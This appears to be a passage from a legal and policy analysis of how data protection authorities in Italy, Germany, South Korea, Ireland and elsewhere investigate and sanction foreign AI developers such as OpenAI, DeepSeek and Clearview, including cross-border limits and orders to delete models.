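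Only the rule on high-risk systems gives authorities full access to training datasets. The duties on those systems start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right of access will therefore be of little use against a hospital's lung-cancer software until August 2028, and by then the developer may have deleted the data. Italy was still preparing the decree on its national authorities' powers in July 2026, when its data protection authority gave an opinion on a draft (Garante Privacy, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna*, 2026).

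China's duty applies to any company that offers a generative AI service to the public there. It covers a model that Alibaba pretrained in Malaysia as well as one pretrained in Hangzhou, although officials would depend on the company's explanation of the Malaysian training run. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, the internet regulator can have it blocked.

### What OpenAI showed Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, started investigating ChatGPT in March 2023, after a bug showed users the titles of other people's chats. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there. Twelve days later the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain its training to users and non-users, let both object to it, choose consent or legitimate interest as its legal basis for training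 on users' data, and check users' ages. None of the conditions required OpenAI to show its training data or retrain the model.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and the service came back. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that this remedy left a gap because the Garante restricted the service but not the model, where personal data may already have been embedded.

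*Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024) reports that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, gathered its evidence through two written requests, in April and October 2023. OpenAI replied that it had trained on public web pages, licensed data, and material from users and hired trainers. It said that more than 99% of the pretraining data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, and that the rest was licensed or came from OpenAI itself. It also sent a risk assessment and an undated assessment of its legitimate interest. When the Garante asked whether OpenAI used tools to find names, places and dates in the text, the company referred it to an earlier answer about safeguards. The Garante therefore learned roughly as much about the data as anyone can now learn from the summaries that developers publish.

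Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was able to bring its case against OpenAI without the training dataset. It found that OpenAI couldn't show it had chosen a legal basis for training by 30 November 2022, when it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI had also told non-users nothing about the training, failed to check users' ages, failed to report to the Garante a bug that exposed user data, and run a publicity campaign without the Garante's agreement. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) puts the €15 million fine at 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover. The Garante left the harder question of whether legitimate interest justified the training to the Irish authority.

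OpenAI argued that the GDPR hadn't covered it before the launch, because it had no European base, offered nothing to Europeans and didn't monitor them. The Garante replied that OpenAI needed a legal basis for the training by launch day at the latest, and reasonably earlier. On that view, a developer that trains a model before entering Europe needs a legal basis for that training by the time it starts serving Europeans.

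### Why the fine didn't survive

Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the fine imposed by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, on 18 March because of a dispute over which authority could act. It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company answers in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU base. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings and almost nine months before it fined the company.

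The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024, and it had sent Ireland only the continuing ones. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. She relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves with the company until an authority makes its final decision. She also objected that a court would have to examine the breaches before it could tell which authority was competent.

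Her reading avoids having several authorities rule on one company, but it assumes that Ireland can take over. The critique *Establish, Then Escape?* questions this because a lead authority's competence comes from the company's base, and OpenAI had none in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. If so, perhaps no authority can punish the launch. The article also notes that about a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, which has no EU base. If DeepSeek opened an office in Dublin and had it recognised a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, that fine and every other pending one would be invalid. These objections seem strong to the extent that Ireland can't act, which no court has decided.

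The Garante issued the only final GDPR decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). When the judgment came out, the Garante said it couldn't yet assess whether to appeal. The 2023 order achieved more than the fine did, because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and added the notice, the opt-out and the age check within weeks.

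### DeepSeek's answers to three regulators

On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, gave DeepSeek 20 days to say which personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and what data it used to train its models, including any scraped data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it hadn't entered the Italian market and didn't plan to, had removed its app from the Italian stores, and wasn't subject to the GDPR. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) found that DeepSeek plainly served people in Italy, had failed to cooperate and had no representative in the EU. It barred the company from processing the data of people in Italy.

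The order blocked DeepSeek only in part. The website stayed open to existing users, and Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, reports that people who had already downloaded the app could keep using it. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers, but it couldn't order them to cut off the site. Italian law allows such orders against pirated football and illegal betting, but not for breaches of privacy law.

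The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to withdraw its apps, stop sending data to China or meet the GDPR's transfer rules. The company did none of these. On 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. They had to review her report but could reject it. By August Google had said it didn't intend to remove the app and Apple hadn't responded, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* asks whether Apple and Google should be judging complex GDPR disputes, since an app could become "illegal" in one country and stay available in another.

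South Korea's regulator got much further. DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean stores in February 2025 while the regulator investigated. The company handed over documents on its foreign transfers, an official told Korea JoongAng Daily (*DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent data to four or five companies in China and the United States without proper consent, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025). The data included what users typed, and users had no way to opt out of AI training.

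South Korea's regulator recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano, a ByteDance affiliate, and appoint a representative in the country. DeepSeek had ten days to accept the advice, which would then be equivalent to an official order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). DeepSeek accepted part of the advice, published a Korean privacy policy and resumed downloads on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

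DeepSeek most likely cooperated more with South Korea than with Italy because it wanted to stay in South Korea, whereas it had told Italy that it didn't operate there. South Korea also gave it a way to return, while the Italian order took effect immediately and set no conditions for lifting it. Even in South Korea, the documents officials saw were about data transfers, which are much easier to hand over than a training set.

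### Clearview's unpaid fines

Foreign regulators have repeatedly fined Clearview AI, but there's no public sign that it has paid any of the fines. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for scraping photos of people's faces, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The authorities also ordered it to stop collecting the data, and most told it to delete what it had. Clearview didn't reply when the French authority first gave it two months to comply, and France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 because it hadn't complied.

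Regulators could still learn a good deal about the database without inspecting it, because Clearview had sent several Europeans their own photographs when they asked what it held on them. This won't work with a language model, because its developer can usually say that it can't find a particular person in the data.

In the 2025 ruling, British judges decided that the Information Commissioner had the power to act against Clearview, but sent the question of whether the £7.5 million fine was right back to a lower tribunal. Even if the Commissioner wins there and in the Court of Appeal, he will still have to collect the money from a company with no British office and check from Britain that it has deleted its images of British people.

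Deleting the photographs might not be enough either. According to Sun and colleagues, Clearview told regulators that its matching algorithm was neutral and separate from its database. If a regulator accepted that, the company could delete the faces and keep an algorithm it had trained on faces. Clearview still operates in most of the United States.

### Ireland and Grok

The Irish authority had none of these difficulties when X trained its Grok chatbot on Europeans' posts, because X has its European headquarters in Dublin. The authority could take X to court, where a judge could punish it for breaking a promise. It also got a result faster than in any of the other cases, since X suspended its use of the posts on the first day in court. But the press reports of the settlement mention no outside check on whether X had deleted the posts.

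The authority opened a formal inquiry into that training in April 2025. That inquiry is the better test of Article 58, because the authority can demand records, question staff in Dublin and fine the Irish company. But the model and the chips are in the United States with xAI, so inspectors still can't examine them in person. The inquiry may also be slow, since the one into TikTok's transfers took more than three and a half years.

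### What stops an inspection at the border

Fines are the weakest tool because courts generally don't enforce another country's public penalties, and no treaty makes an exception for data protection. Many American states will recognise a foreign court's award of damages, but their laws on foreign judgments specifically exclude fines. A regulator can therefore collect from a company abroad only if the company has assets within the regulator's reach or chooses to pay.

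The GDPR requires most companies that fall under it but have no EU base to appoint a representative there. An authority can send the representative questions and ask for the register of processing but, in the EDPB's reading, can't make the representative pay the company's fine. DeepSeek appointed no representative, and the penalty for that is another fine. The American chatbot company Character.AI appointed one late, which was among the reasons the Garante fined it €158,000 in July 2026, according to the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

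China's Data Security Law and its privacy law, both from 2021, also forbid organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. Those bodies probably include data protection authorities. A company that breaks the Data Security Law's ban can be fined up to five million yuan (about €600,000) and lose its licence. So even if DeepSeek had wanted to let the Berlin commissioner search its training data, it would probably have needed approval first. DeepSeek did give documents to South Korea, but whether it needed approval to do so isn't public.

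The EU has a milder version of the same rule. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a foreign court or authority doesn't by itself justify sending personal data abroad. The Stockholm hospital couldn't hand over its scans just because an American or Chinese regulator demanded them.

If a company trained a lung model on scans from Stockholm, Boston and Shanghai, the Swedish authority could inspect whatever Stockholm scans remain, but it would need Chinese approval to see those in Shanghai. The Boston hospital could show its scans voluntarily, but no Swedish order could force it to. Regulators would do better to agree on a common set of questions, have each country's officials examine the scans held there, and exchange only the totals.

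In 2024 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reported on interviews with data protection authorities in all 27 member states. Many also said that they lacked staff and that individual complaints left them little time for their own investigations. Few authorities have engineers who could examine a training set, and the companies can outspend them in court.

An authority with access wouldn't have to read everything, though. If one document in 1,000 contains someone's health details, a random sample of 3,000 documents will include at least one such document with a probability of

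$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95$$

One official could read the sample in about two and a half weeks at two minutes per document. The authority would have to draw the sample itself, since a developer could pick only unproblematic documents. Sampling can show that a developer used a common kind of data, but officials would need to search the whole set on the developer's computers to find one clinic's 1,000 reports among ten billion documents.

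### Pressure through others

When regulators can't reach a foreign developer, they can act against the organisations in their own jurisdiction that use its product. In 2021 the Swedish authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used Clearview unlawfully. The same approach would work against a hospital or bank that uses a foreign developer's model, and it needs no cooperation from abroad. But it penalises an organisation that may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

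Authorities can also investigate together. Britain and Australia ran a joint investigation of Clearview from 2020 to 2021, which saved them from collecting the same evidence twice, but they enforced their laws separately. Australia ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of Australians' faces and to delete those it had, and Britain later fined it. In 2024 Australia's privacy commissioner decided further action against Clearview wasn't warranted. European authorities have coordinated their work on ChatGPT since April 2023 through an EDPB taskforce, which produced preliminary views but no joint decision.

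A regulator's most promising partner is usually its counterpart in the developer's own country. Under a 2006 American law, the FTC can use its investigative powers to gather evidence for a foreign agency. Italy's Garante could in principle have asked the FTC to do this in its investigation of OpenAI, though the FTC is free to refuse. European authorities have no comparable arrangement with China's regulator.

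### Can a regulator order a developer to delete the model?

The FTC has reached several settlements that require companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021, Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, agreed to delete the algorithms along with the pictures it had wrongly kept. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar requirement in 2023 over face recognition in its shops. All three companies were American, and all three settled. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement because the FTC couldn't search every computer for copies.

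South Korea's privacy regulator has sought the deletion of a model built by a foreign company. Kakao Pay, a Korean payment company, had sent customers' data to the Chinese payment company Alipay, which used them to build a model for scoring customers. According to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, the regulator declared the transfer illegal and used that breach to justify deleting the model. The case is a notable precedent for transfer law because the regulator treated the model as a product of the unlawful export. Kakao Pay's business in South Korea presumably gave the regulator some leverage over Alipay.

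According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion, European authorities can also order a developer to delete the unlawfully used part of a dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order the deletion of the whole dataset or the model, provided that this is proportionate. That condition will protect most large models. A small face-recognition model costs little to retrain, but a large language model may have cost hundreds of millions of euros and may serve millions of people who have nothing to do with the breach. No authority is known to have ordered the deletion of a large language model.

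If a model trained unlawfully isn't deleted, the EDPB says that whether anyone may keep using it depends on whether it still contains personal data and on who is using it. If the developer uses a model that still contains personal data, the authority has to decide case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. For example, a developer that now relies on legitimate interest may have a weaker case because people couldn't have expected the unlawful training. Another company that uses the model has to check how it was trained, and the check must be more thorough if its use poses more risk.

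Under the EDPB's exception for anonymous models, unlawful training doesn't affect a model's later use. A developer that trained a model unlawfully, removed the personal data from it and deleted the dataset could therefore keep the model and risk only a fine, which a company with no European assets might not pay. But the EDPB requires developers to show that their models are anonymous, so a company that refuses to answer questions, as DeepSeek largely did in Italy, can't easily use the exception.

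An order to delete a model also comes too late once its weights are public. If a European authority ordered DeepSeek to delete a model and DeepSeek obeyed, thousands of copies would remain on other people's computers. A clinic in Berlin can run one on its own machine without sending anything to China. In the EDPB's view, though, the clinic can't ignore a finding by an authority or court that the developer trained the model unlawfully. Such a finding may therefore stop the clinic from using the model, even if nobody can enforce it in Hangzhou.
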